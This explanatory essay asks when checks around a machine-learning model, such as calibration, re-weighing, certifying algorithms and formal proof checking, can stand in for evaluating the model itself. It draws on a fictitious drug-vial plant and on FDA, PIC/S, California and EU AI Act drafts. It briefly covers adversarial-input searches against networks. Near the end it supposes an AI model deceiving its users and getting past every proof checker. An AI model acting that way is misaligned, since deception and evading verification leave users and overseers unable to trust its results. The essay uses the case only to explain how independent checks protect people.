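# When checks around a machine-learning model can replace evaluation of the model itself

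## What the question is and the terms it needs

Factories, laboratories and hospitals usually use a machine-learning model as one step in a longer procedure that also involves instruments, other software and people. An operator may argue that the model needs no separate evaluation because independent checks, repeated measurements and calibration against known standards will catch its mistakes. This reasoning comes from measurement science and safety engineering, where people have long relied on devices without examining their internal workings, and it holds in some settings.

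A fictitious plant, used as an example here and later with invented numbers, fills glass vials with 10 mL of an injectable drug. A vial is acceptable if it holds 9.80 to 10.20 mL. A camera photographs each vial, and a neural network (a program built from many simple calculating units, whose connection strengths are set by training on examples) estimates the volume from the picture. The plant also measures vials independently by weighing them. The question is whether anyone then has to examine the neural network.

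The network is the *learned component* of the procedure, a part whose behaviour came from training on data and not from rules that someone wrote. OIML, the international body for legal metrology (measurement that the law regulates, such as shop scales and fuel pumps), similarly describes machine learning as improving through data "rather than hard-coded programming". *Surrounding verification* means the checks, redundancy, calibration and outside tests that people apply to a procedure containing such a component. An operator who puts the vial on a balance is doing this, and can do it without knowing that a neural network exists. *Model-level evaluation* means examining the model itself: its training data, its internals, or its behaviour across inputs beyond one use. For example, an engineer might ask whether the training images included amber glass.

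Finally, *low-risk* is an assessor's judgement, made without model-level evaluation, that the component's errors are acceptably unlikely to cause harm in a stated use. The judgement applies to that use, not to the model itself. Suppose the plant weighs every vial before release, then copies the same network to a second line that fills a stronger drug, with a tolerance of 0.05 mL and no balance. The network is unchanged, but the old judgement does not cover the second line. The UK's National Physical Laboratory notes in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that AI outputs are often specific to their context. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from shipping. Pictures of vessels from the Antarctic and from warm seas differ in ship type, light and image quality,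 so a detector that works on one set may not work on the other.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Most of the tools for judging a procedure from outside come from metrology, the science of measurement, and metrologists use some ordinary words in narrow senses. The definitions below come from the third edition of their common dictionary, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). ISO/IEC's draft of the next edition went to ballot in April 2026.

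The *measurand* is the quantity someone intends to measure, which may differ from the quantity the equipment responds to. JCGM's entry *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is wanted while the room is at 23 °C. The rod is slightly longer at 23 °C, so the technician has to correct for the difference. In the plant, the measurand is the volume of liquid, but the camera records the height of the liquid's surface. A vial that is 1% wider inside than usual holds about 2% more liquid at the same height. The extra 0.20 mL equals the whole tolerance, and a network that relies on height alone will miss it.

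The *error* of a measurement is the reported value minus the true value. If the network reports 10.12 mL for a vial that holds 10.05 mL, the error is +0.07 mL. Nobody on the line knows the error, because nobody knows the true volume. The plant can instead state the *uncertainty*, a number that describes the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. With an uncertainty of ±0.10 mL, a report of 10.12 mL is compatible with any volume from 10.02 to 10.22 mL. The top of that range is above the upper limit, even though the reported value is within the limit. Adel and colleagues regard a measurement reported without its uncertainty as incomplete.

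To find the error, the plant needs a *reference value*, which is a value established independently and accurately enough to judge another result by. The plant can get one by weighing the vial empty and full. If the difference is 10.05 g and the liquid has a density of 1.00 g/mL, the vial holds 10.05 mL. A kitchen scale accurate to the nearest gram would also be independent, but it would be too inaccurate, because a gram of this liquid is five times the tolerance.

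JCGM defines *calibration* as a process with two steps. A technician first compares an instrument's readings with the known values of measurement standards, then uses the relation between them to turn later readings into results. If a balance shows 10.02 g for a 10.00 g standard weight and 20.04 g for a 20.00 g one, it reads 0.2% high, so a later reading of 15.03 g means 15.00 g. The technician need not adjust the balance. Both steps carry uncertainties from the standards and the readings.

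*Traceability* is an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, from a result to a recognised standard. The plant calibrates its balance with weights, a calibration laboratory has compared those weights with more accurate ones, and the chain ends at a national metrology institute, the body that keeps a country's measurement standards. JCGM's entry *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines traceability as a property of the measurement result, so owning a good balance is not enough to make a result traceable. People who work on AI also use the word for the documented record of the data and steps that produced a model. *Strategic Research Agenda 2023* (Heidenreich, Bär and colleagues, 2026), the research plan of Europe's metrology network for mathematics and statistics, uses it this way at one point. Such a record is useful to an auditor, but it cannot connect a reported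 volume to the litre.

*Proficiency testing* compares a laboratory's results on distributed samples with reference values or with other laboratories' results. An organiser might send a dozen plants sealed vials, each containing 9.95 mL. If eleven plants report between 9.93 and 9.97 mL and one reports 10.15 mL, that plant has a problem its own staff may never have noticed. Organisers convert such differences into standard scores.

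### Why laboratories trust instruments they do not open

A technician who uses a digital thermometer has no circuit diagram and would gain little from one. Comparing the thermometer's readings with a few known temperatures is easier and more convincing. In the simplest case, described in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine (2023), the instrument responds linearly, so only two numbers need estimating, and comparison with two standards at different temperatures is enough. *Instrument calibration over a regime*, in the handbook of the US standards institute (NIST), also describes a linear response by an intercept and a slope. If the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, within measurement error, the instrument needs no calibration.

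The method can even cope with damage that nobody has looked at. Thermocouples, which infer temperature from a voltage, degrade in great heat and start to give false readings by an unknown amount. Adel and colleagues describe a thermocouple from the National Physical Laboratory with a small metal ingot sealed inside. As the furnace heats up the ingot melts, the indicated temperature levels off for a while, and because the melting temperature of the metal is known, the user can recalibrate the device on the spot. What the heat did to the wires does not matter. (The laboratory has since given the job of finding the start of the plateau to a machine-learning model, one with a small number of parameters that a person can interpret. Learned components turn up inside checks too.)

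Checking a thermometer at two points justifies trusting the whole scale only if the thermometer behaves predictably between them, and the check itself cannot show that. Somebody, usually the designer, knew from physics how the sensing material responds to temperature and had reason to expect a smooth curve. The technician who never opens the case is relying on that person's knowledge. The long record of trusting closed instruments is therefore a weaker precedent for trusting a neural network than it first appears, because even when the users didn't know how the instruments worked inside, someone else did.

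### Right at every tested point and wrong between them

Adel and colleagues treat a neural network used in a measuring procedure as a measurement model, the formula that turns inputs into a result. Such a formula usually comes from physics, but the network's is fitted to calibration data and generally has no straightforward physical meaning. The network has so many adjustable numbers that very different curves could fit the same data, and nothing guarantees that training will produce one that behaves well away from those data.

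Suppose engineers test the vial network at 9.6, 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 mL and find it accurate to within 0.03 mL every time. Similar results for a balance would be strong evidence about its accuracy at 9.9 mL, but for the network they are evidence only about 9.9 mL in vials that look like the test vials. The network's input is an image, perhaps a million pixel values, which can change with droplets on the glass, foam, a new label or an ageing lamp as well as with volume. The network might read a vial holding 9.5 mL as 10.0 mL because of a ring of foam near the 10 mL mark, and the tests at different volumes would not have revealed this error. Heidenreich and colleagues warn more generally that a model may behave unpredictably, with no stated uncertainty to cover it, when inputs are unexpected or only loosely related to the training set.

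People who search for such inputs on purpose find them. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) reports a search on a network that calculates voltages in an electricity grid. For each combination of ten training points and nine places in the grid, the search looked for altered inputs that would produce a badly wrong answer. Of these 90 searches, 64 reached a solution, and most of the solutions changed two input values or fewer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains that in image classifiers, which are more similar to the vial network, the altered picture can look identical to the original and still get a different label. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses physics to define failure for a network that predicts tsunami wave heights. The network fails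 if a 0.5% change in the input measurements moves the predicted surface elevation by 0.3. The physical process is stable, so a jump like that must come from the network.

Nobody on a filling line is searching for images that the model gets wrong. These searches show that such images exist, but not how often an ordinary vial would produce one, which could be almost never. Results without an adversary can look much better. In *Microring Resonator Dispersion Metrology with Neural Networks* (2026), a network estimates the dimensions of tiny ring-shaped light guides. With noise-free inputs, its average error stayed below 1 nm, and at most one test case was off by more than 10 nm. Moderate noise raised the average only to between 0.7 and 2.1 nm, a gradual decline of the kind expected from a decent instrument. Still, an excellent average is compatible with an isolated error more than ten times as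 large, and isolated errors do the harm when inspecting drug vials.

Looking inside the network does not quickly solve the problem either. An assessor can have every weight in a deep network and still be unable to judge how it will perform in complex situations, which OIML calls the "black-box" dilemma.

### Two starting positions

If a plant weighs every vial on a properly calibrated balance and discards any outside the limits, a network that guessed at random would waste time but harm nobody, and examining its training data would not make patients safer. On this view, only the checked result matters. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, comes closest to giving the view official support. It defines model risk as the chance that an output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm,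 "and not risk intrinsic to the model". One of its examples is a vial-filling line, though it does not waive evaluation there. But a plant buys the camera because weighing every vial is slow, so it will eventually want to weigh fewer, and the safety of each unweighed vial will then depend on the network.

The opposite view is that an AI application needs its own verification before anyone uses it. Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) argue this on behalf of the Swiss metrology institute METAS in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*. They want AI applications in metrology verified before use and periodically afterwards, and they hold that any result such an application contributes to should be as good as one from a classical instrument alone. In legal metrology, they find it "not imaginable" to run one without prior verification. Their main reason is that a buyer can normally assume a product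 keeps the properties its maker warranted, but AI applications are prone to change their behaviour just after commissioning and during operation. The user therefore has to control for something like an instrument's bias or drift.

Zeuner and Couvreur propose 15 testing steps, covering three matters (a safe and secure operating environment, regular functioning and a competent user) in each of five phases from design to disposal. Several items concern the model itself, including the qualification of training data and the choice of algorithms. They allow that in-house solutions may be sufficient for research, and for products on the market they say only that a conformity test "may be advisable". The scheme is still under development, and they report no trial in which it caught a fault that ordinary checks had missed. Their main reason also needs a qualification, because a network with frozen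 weights computes the same function until somebody installs an update. The glass, the lamp and the product in front of the camera do change, which is a real problem, but checks on the final result might also detect it.

Heidenreich and colleagues, whose group includes METAS staff, have a more demanding argument for looking at the model. They hold that nobody can establish confidence in how a model will handle new data unless its predictions have an explanation in physical terms. This asks of the network what the thermometer's designer could supply and the technician took for granted. A defender of the checked result can answer that a weighed vial is a weighed vial, whatever the network's reasons were. The answer is sound for that vial. For the vials that nobody weighs, the defender needs evidence about the checks, and seven conditions set out what the evidence has to establish:

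1. The operator has stated the use and the tolerable error.
2. Every output that could do harm goes through a check before it takes effect.
3. The assessor knows the share of harmful errors that the check catches.
4. The model and the check do not fail together.
5. Calibration ties the final result to reference values, with a stated uncertainty, over the range in use.
6. Outside tests confirm this under ordinary working conditions.
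7. The operator notices drift and changes, and either one reopens the judgement.

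## Working out how much depends on the model's output

Before judging any check, an assessor needs to write down the decision that the model helps someone make, the error that this decision can tolerate, the worst credible harm that a wrong decision could cause, and the other evidence that bears on the decision. In the fictitious plant, the decision is whether to release a particular vial. The limits of 9.80 and 10.20 mL apply to the liquid and not to the network's error, so the tolerable error depends on which readings the plant accepts for release. If the plant releases every vial that the network reads as 9.80 mL or more, an error of only 0.02 mL can let through a vial that holds 9.79 mL. If the plant releases only vials with readings between 9.90 and 10.10 mL, the network can be wrong by up to 0.10 mL without passing a bad vial, but the plant will throw away some good ones.

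To estimate the worst harm, suppose nurses draw five 2 mL doses from each vial. If a vial holds only 9.5 mL, the fifth patient gets 1.5 mL, a quarter less than prescribed. That hardly matters for a vitamin but could matter for an anaesthetic. The opposite mistake, rejecting a good vial, costs money but harms no patient.

The other evidence might come from a balance that weighs every vial or only twenty per batch, or there might be none. Regulators who have written rules for such cases agree that other evidence or human work around the model can matter, but they disagree about what counts and how much evaluation of the model it can replace.

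### Influence and consequence in the FDA's draft

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 turns these entries into a rating. A company first defines the question that the model helps to answer. It then describes the model's role and states whether it will use other evidence alongside the output. Next it rates two factors separately. *Model influence* is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is the significance of the harm if the answer is wrong, based on the harm's severity and probability. The *model risk* rises when either factor rises. The scheme draws on a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based models of medical devices.

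FDA applies it to two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company is developing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose, but the data showed that some had a low risk of reacting. For a new trial, the company wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics recorded at the start. Participants classed as low-risk would go home after the dose, and the others would stay. The model's output alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low-risk may have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly, so the consequence is high too. FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

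Overall accuracy could easily mislead a company in this case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 200 participants would have the reaction, and that the model picks out nine of them and nobody else. The model is correct for 199 of the 200 people, or 99.5%, but one person still has a life-threatening reaction at home. The company therefore has to define the tolerable error as a number of missed reactions.

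The second case resembles the fictitious plant. Drug B is an injectable drug in a multi-dose vial, and its manufacturer wants an AI system to inspect the fill level of every vial from images. Fill volume is a critical quality attribute, meaning that a batch cannot be released unless its fill volume is right. If a vial contains too little liquid, staff may be unable to withdraw the labeled amount, or may combine several vials to make up one dose. Either can lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the fill volume of a representative sample from each batch before release, independently of the AI system, so FDA rates the model's influence as low. The resulting model risk is medium.

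### Why the independent check brings the rating to medium and not to low

FDA asks companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the model. The release sample is part of how the manufacturer uses the model, so it can reduce the model's influence but not the consequence. The influence is already low, so a larger sample seems unlikely to bring the total below medium. Reducing the consequence would require a change in what happens after the wrong decision. A pharmacist who measured every dose again before use would presumably reduce it, because FDA counts the probability of the harm as well as its severity.

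A manufacturer could object that medium is too strict. If regulators accepted the plant releasing batches based on the sample before it had a camera, then adding a network that only removes additional vials cannot make the product worse. This argument holds as long as nothing else changes, but it fails if the plant cuts the sample from twenty vials to five, or services the filling machine less often, because it has the camera.

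Medium may also be too lenient, depending on which decision the assessor wrote down. FDA asks whether "vials of Drug B" meet the specification, which could refer to the batch or to each vial. The sample is strong evidence about the batch. If a worn pump leaves every vial 0.3 mL short, the first weighing will show it. But for a single vial that nobody weighed, the network is the only evidence, as in the hospital case.

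Suppose the plant fills 10,000 vials and weighs 20, and a ring of foam makes the network read 10.0 mL for 50 vials that hold only 9.5 mL. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. In about nine out of ten such batches, weighing finds no fault and all 50 vials go out. A single rating of the network's influence would hide the fact that it is low for a fault that affects the whole batch and high for one that affects a few vials.

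Even with a low risk rating, the company would still have to do some evaluation of the model itself. For high-risk models, FDA may ask for everything on a long list that includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, how people labelled the data, the independence of the test data, and performance figures with confidence intervals. For "certain low-risk models", it may ask for minimal information about the model and its development. FDA leaves the information required for medium-risk models to discussion with the company.

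If the evidence about the model is too weak for the model's rating, the company can test it more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls, choose another kind of model, or revise or give up the intended use. It can also bring in other evidence to lower the model's influence. The sponsor of Drug A, for example, could have a physician independently assess every participant before anyone goes home. Using other evidence this way comes close to letting surrounding checks replace knowledge of the model, but FDA offers it as a way to reduce the amount of evaluation, not to skip it.

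None of this is binding. FDA marks the document "Not for implementation", and the US health department's database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The final version would also be a recommendation, so companies could take another approach that satisfies the law.

### Draft Annex 22 and the human operator

European inspectors have drafted rules for almost the same situation. Drug makers in the EU have to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of quality rules with annexes on special subjects. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from an international association of medicines inspectorates, would add an annex on AI. It covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This would include a neural network that inspects vials before release.

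The draft requires the manufacturer to evaluate the model itself in detail. The manufacturer has to describe the inputs the model will receive, including "all common and rare variations", and divide them into subgroups where that makes sense. For the vial network, the subgroups might be clear and amber glass, or the two production lines. The test data have to cover every subgroup, and the people who train the model must not have seen the test data. During testing, the system records which features of an image led to each decision, for instance as a heat map over the image, and someone reviews whether those features are relevant. If the heat map highlighted the label instead of the liquid, that would be a reason to reject the model, even if its answers were right. When the model's confidence in an answer is low, the manufacturer should consider having it output "undecided".

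The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This requirement is relevant to the objection that a camera only adds to what the plant did before. A plant that has never measured how many short vials its human inspectors miss would have to do so before it could make that comparison.

The draft also allows a manufacturer to test a model less if the model only gives an input to a decision that a human operator makes. The description of the intended use then has to set out the operator's responsibility, and the manufacturer has to keep records and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would in any other manual process. PIC/S adds that someone may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how little testing the model has had.

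Here the person is evaluated instead of the model. This is reasonable only if the person can be relied on to notice the model's errors. Experiments on human reviewers can test that, but a written procedure can't settle it. For the same arrangement, FDA asks for an evaluation of the human and the model as a team. This seems better, because a careful inspector and an accurate model can still perform badly together if the inspector stops looking.

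The clauses on reduced testing mention only human operators, so they don't cover a balance that weighs every vial and ejects the bad ones, even though it checks volume better than any person. A manufacturer could still appeal to the draft's general principle that all its measures should depend on the risk to patients and product, but it is uncertain whether an inspector would accept less testing of the network on that ground.

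The draft excludes some models from critical applications, whatever checks surround them. It applies only to static models, whose parameters stay fixed in use, and to deterministic ones, which always give the same output for the same input. PIC/S concludes that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft would therefore exclude a language model that read the vial images, even if a balance then weighed every vial. In non-critical applications, qualified staff must take responsibility for whether the outputs are suitable.

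This exclusion may not last. The consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2025, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor that follows the subject. The responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative models, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop about it on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions the agency wanted answered. It asked how reliably guardrails, meaning controls placed around a model, can prevent or detect invented data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would show that they work and keep working after the model changes. It also asked how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight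 would be enough.

Those are the right questions to ask about any checks around a model, and EMA put them to outside experts, which suggests that regulators did not have settled answers. EMA expected a report from the workshop. The software vendor Scilife notes that the exclusion remains the draft position in the meantime, and IntuitionLabs found that no final text had replaced the draft by August 2026.

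Companies already use such models for GMP work. IntuitionLabs also reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to write specifications and records without adequate human review. People have described it as the agency's first warning letter about overreliance on AI in drug manufacturing.

### Severity times reliance in a California draft

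Laboratories that test water face a similar choice. A July 2026 subcommittee draft on the website of the California Water Boards, the state's water-quality agencies, gives numbers for it. The draft contains several proposals that contradict each other in useful ways.

In the first proposal, a laboratory gives each use of an AI tool two scores from 1 to 5. Severity rates the worst credible effect of a wrong output, from no effect on quality (1) to the release of invalid data or harm (5). Reliance rates how directly and how often the work depends on the output, from occasional advice that nobody uses for decisions (1) to automatic action with little or no independent review (5). The laboratory multiplies the two scores, and the product determines which of five tiers of control applies.

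One worked example concerns peaks in a chromatogram. A chromatograph separates the substances in a sample and draws a curve with a peak for each, and the area under a peak shows how much of the substance is present. Deciding where each peak begins and ends is called integration, and a small shift in those boundaries can move a result from above a legal limit to below it. An AI tool that identifies the peaks and proposes the boundaries scores 5 for severity. It scores 4 for reliance because its output materially influences a decision but qualified staff keep the final approval. The product, 20, falls in the highest tier (17 to 25). The laboratory then has to validate the tool over its whole life, monitor it, test backup and recovery, and have its quality-assurance staff oversee it. If adequate control is not feasible, the laboratory must not use the tool.

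A laboratory can lower the score by checking more, but human review counts only if a technically qualified person does it independently of the tool, keeps a record where one is needed, and could notice the kind of failure in question. The reviewer has to examine the underlying evidence, here the curve itself, and not merely judge whether the AI's answer looks reasonable. If knowledgeable staff verify the complete output and the laboratory uses the tool infrequently, the reliance drops to 2 and the product to 10, which is in the fourth tier. As with FDA's medium rating, more checking cannot lower the tier further, because a separate rule places any tool that receives or interprets raw analytical data in at least the fourth tier, whatever its score. That tier still requires a supplier assessment, a test protocol, independent verification and change control.

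Multiplying the scores is questionable because they are ranks, not quantities. A tool with minor severity that acts automatically scores 2 × 5 = 10, the same as a tool with critical severity when an expert verifies every output. The reliance scale also combines how often people use a tool and how well they check its output, so a laboratory that used the peak finder every day and fully verified every output would not fit any of the five descriptions well.

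The second proposal sorts activities by how close they are to the path from sample to report. Its highest class covers the calculation, transformation or interpretation of raw instrument data, and specifically includes peak integration. The permitted use listed for that class is "AI use prohibited". So the first proposal would let a laboratory use the AI peak finder after validation, while the second would forbid it even if two chemists repeated every integration by hand.

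A third proposal, adapted from a worksheet for business continuity planning, adds up five scores. One is for how easily people can notice a failure, which neither FDA's two factors nor the severity and reliance scores count separately. FDA says in a footnote that some risk tools do include it. Manual integration scores 3 for impact, 2 for noticing failures, 1 for having a backup, 2 for the effort of switching to it and 3 for the impact of unnoticed failures. The total of 11 is just enough for the top tier. If the laboratory could easily notice failures, the second score would fall to 1 and the total to 10, one tier lower. A better check can therefore lower the tier under this proposal, but nobody has tied the one-point difference to a measured rate of detection.

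The California Water Boards' document is a working draft that does not bind laboratories, and its proposals cannot all take effect together. It is useful because it shows that people who know the same laboratories well can disagree about the same task, some concluding "validate it" and others "never".

### Exempt tasks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act differs from the other three in being law already, in force since 1 August 2024. It places duties on high-risk systems, which include a closed list of uses in eight areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a system on that list treat it as not high-risk if the system is intended for at least one of the following:

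- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment

Such a system is exempt because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This test differs from FDA's low influence, although the two sound similar. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the four conditions narrowly. In their visa office example, a system can scan files, convert them to text, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it also labels some documents as "less useful", because that is a value judgement. The guidelines also treat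 showing an official the relevant legal provisions as preparatory work, but not recommending an answer in the individual case.

A provider cannot obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The human's role matters only as evidence of what the system's task is. Under the second and third conditions, a human finishes the work before the AI is used, so the human's result would still exist even if the AI failed completely.

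The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for deviations from a company's earlier hiring decisions. Such a system could fall under the third condition, but this one also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

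A provider also cannot obtain the exemption by dividing a system into harmless parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system, even if they are AI agents that work together. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses, the Commission will regard those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

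A provider that does qualify gets far more relief than FDA or PIC/S would give, because none of the Act's duties for high-risk systems applies to the exempt system. The provider makes the assessment itself, documents it before putting the system on the market and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, disagree with it and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Act doesn't separately test whether the system could cause harm, and the Commission accepts that some risks may remain. This is a weakness, because a search tool that fails to find the one provision in an applicant's favour has done only preparatory work, but the official may decide wrongly as a result.

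The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act. It kept the duties to document and register exempt systems but simplified registration. The rules for high-risk systems in the eight areas now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them in draft on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

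The vial network falls into none of the eight areas, so Article 6(3) would not apply to it. The amendment also contains a rule on quality control for AI in regulated products, which a different part of Article 6 covers. Under this rule, a system used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. The European Parliament and Council did not specify whether a failure "would endanger" anyone when an independent check backs up the system, so a manufacturer that has such a check, such as a good balance, would want to raise the question.

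### The same balance under different rules

Suppose the plant stops sampling and weighs all 10,000 vials on a calibrated balance that ejects every vial outside the limits. The 50 vials with foam, which a sample of 20 would usually have missed, now stay in the factory. This protects patients much better, but under FDA's scheme the model's influence is still low, the consequence is still high, and the model risk is still medium. The rating does not reflect the better check, though FDA could take it into account when it discusses the details with the company.

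Draft Annex 22 has no specific relief for an automatic balance but would give some to a human inspector, who is probably worse at the task. California's first proposal, if applied to a factory, would take the balance into account. Without any check, the network would score 5 × 5 = 25. With a mandatory check on every vial, the reliance might fall to 3 and the score to 15, one tier lower. Under Article 6(3), the balance would not matter, because a network that evaluates each vial is doing neither procedural nor preparatory work.

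The disagreement is over whether a regulator should look at the output's purpose or at what happens to the output afterwards. Purpose is more practical to assess, because an official can find it in the instructions for use and a company cannot change it by writing "a human reviews all results" into a procedure that nobody follows. But this approach treats effective and useless checks alike. FDA and the first California proposal look at what happens afterwards, which reflects the harm more accurately, but their scales are coarse. A rating of "low influence" can apply whether twenty vials are weighed or ten thousand. To distinguish these cases, an assessor needs to know what share of the bad vials the check catches, and none of these rules requires anyone to state that share as a number.

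## Choosing a check and estimating what it misses

The share of bad vials that a check catches depends first on what the check can establish. The most informative check is complete verification, which determines whether each output is right. Suppose a program plans how to pack 10,000 vials into cartons that can each weigh at most 5 kg. Finding a good plan may be hard, but a few lines of code can confirm that every vial appears exactly once and that no carton is too heavy. A plan that passes is valid regardless of how the program found it.

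Weighing a vial is an independent re-measurement, which establishes a little less than an exact check would because the balance has its own error. If its uncertainty is ±0.03 mL, a vial that holds 9.79 mL may be measured at 9.81 mL and pass, but one that holds 9.5 mL will still fail. Such a check catches nearly all large errors and a much smaller share of those near the limit.

Plausibility limits exclude only outputs that are very unlikely to be right. The plant might reject any reading below 5 mL or above 12 mL. This would catch a reading of 0 mL from a camera with a covered lens. It would not catch the error when foam makes a 9.5 mL vial look like a 10.0 mL one, because 10.0 mL is the most plausible reading.

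Sampling applies one of these checks to some of the outputs and none to the rest.

### Answers that come with a proof

Complete verification can bring the detection rate close to 100% without anyone studying how the model fails. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea into a theory of program checkers. Proving that a program is correct for every input is hard, so a program checker checks only the answer at hand. It receives the program and the input, and it may run the program on other inputs. It almost certainly accepts the answer if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost certainly reports a bug if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the program fails on some other input, the checker may do either. The checker can make mistakes because it relies on random choices, but repeating them makes a mistake as unlikely as the user wants.

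In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a random test for checking the product of two square matrices (tables of numbers). If A and B have 1,000 rows each, multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes about a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the checker draws a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. The two always agree if C is right, and differ with a probability of at least one half if C is wrong anywhere. After 20 independent draws, the chance of missing a wrong product is below one in a million. Unlike most guarantees available to assessors, this detection rate holds for every possible wrong answer, including one designed to pass the test, as long as the designer cannot predict the draws.

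A *certifying algorithm* makes its answers easier to check by returning evidence with them. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheme in which the program takes an input x and returns an answer y and a witness w. A separate checker accepts y only if w proves that y is the correct answer for x.

Their first example is equivalent to asking whether a night shift can be split into two teams so that nobody has to work with a colleague they have quarrelled with. A conventional program outputs only yes or no, and the shift supervisor cannot tell whether it is right. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also lists the two teams, and anyone can check that no quarrel falls within a team. If the answer is no, it lists a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people, such as Anna with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Anna. Neighbours in the ring have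 to be in different teams, so the teams must alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of people. To check a no, the supervisor needs to know only that such a ring makes the split impossible, not that every impossible case contains one.

When the checker rejects an output, the user can't tell whether the answer was wrong or only the witness, so they discard both. A program that never produced a valid witness would be useless but harmless. McConnell and colleagues were writing about conventional programs, but they note that the approach also protects against wrong algorithms and lets people use algorithms too complicated for them to understand. With the same checker, a neural network that produced the teams and the ring would be as safe to use as any other program.

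More than 100 certifying algorithms are known, but many problems still have none. Reading a fill volume from a photograph can't be certified this way, because a photograph contains no proof of how much liquid is in the glass. The checker also doesn't test whether its input is correct, so if the supervisor's list of quarrels is out of date, the program will produce a valid proof about the outdated list.

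### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics the witness is a proof, and computers can check proofs written in a suitable language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians for writing such proofs. Its *kernel*, a fairly small program, checks every step, so a mistake elsewhere in Lean, or by the person or machine that wrote the proof, does not let a false theorem through.

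Formal proofs were long rare because people had to write out every step. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals 0, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping.

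The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives their reasons. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof.

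Individual mathematicians ran their own checks and published the logs. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the independent checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result on all 175,187 files. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed all six kernels Rubinstein ran on it.

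Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and traces the hypothesis back to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The certification required neither a finished guide nor an examination of Claude. If an assessor had discovered that half of Claude's training data was wrong, or that Claude was trying to deceive its users, the theorem would be just as certain, unless the model had also found a way past all the checkers.

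### What people still have to trust

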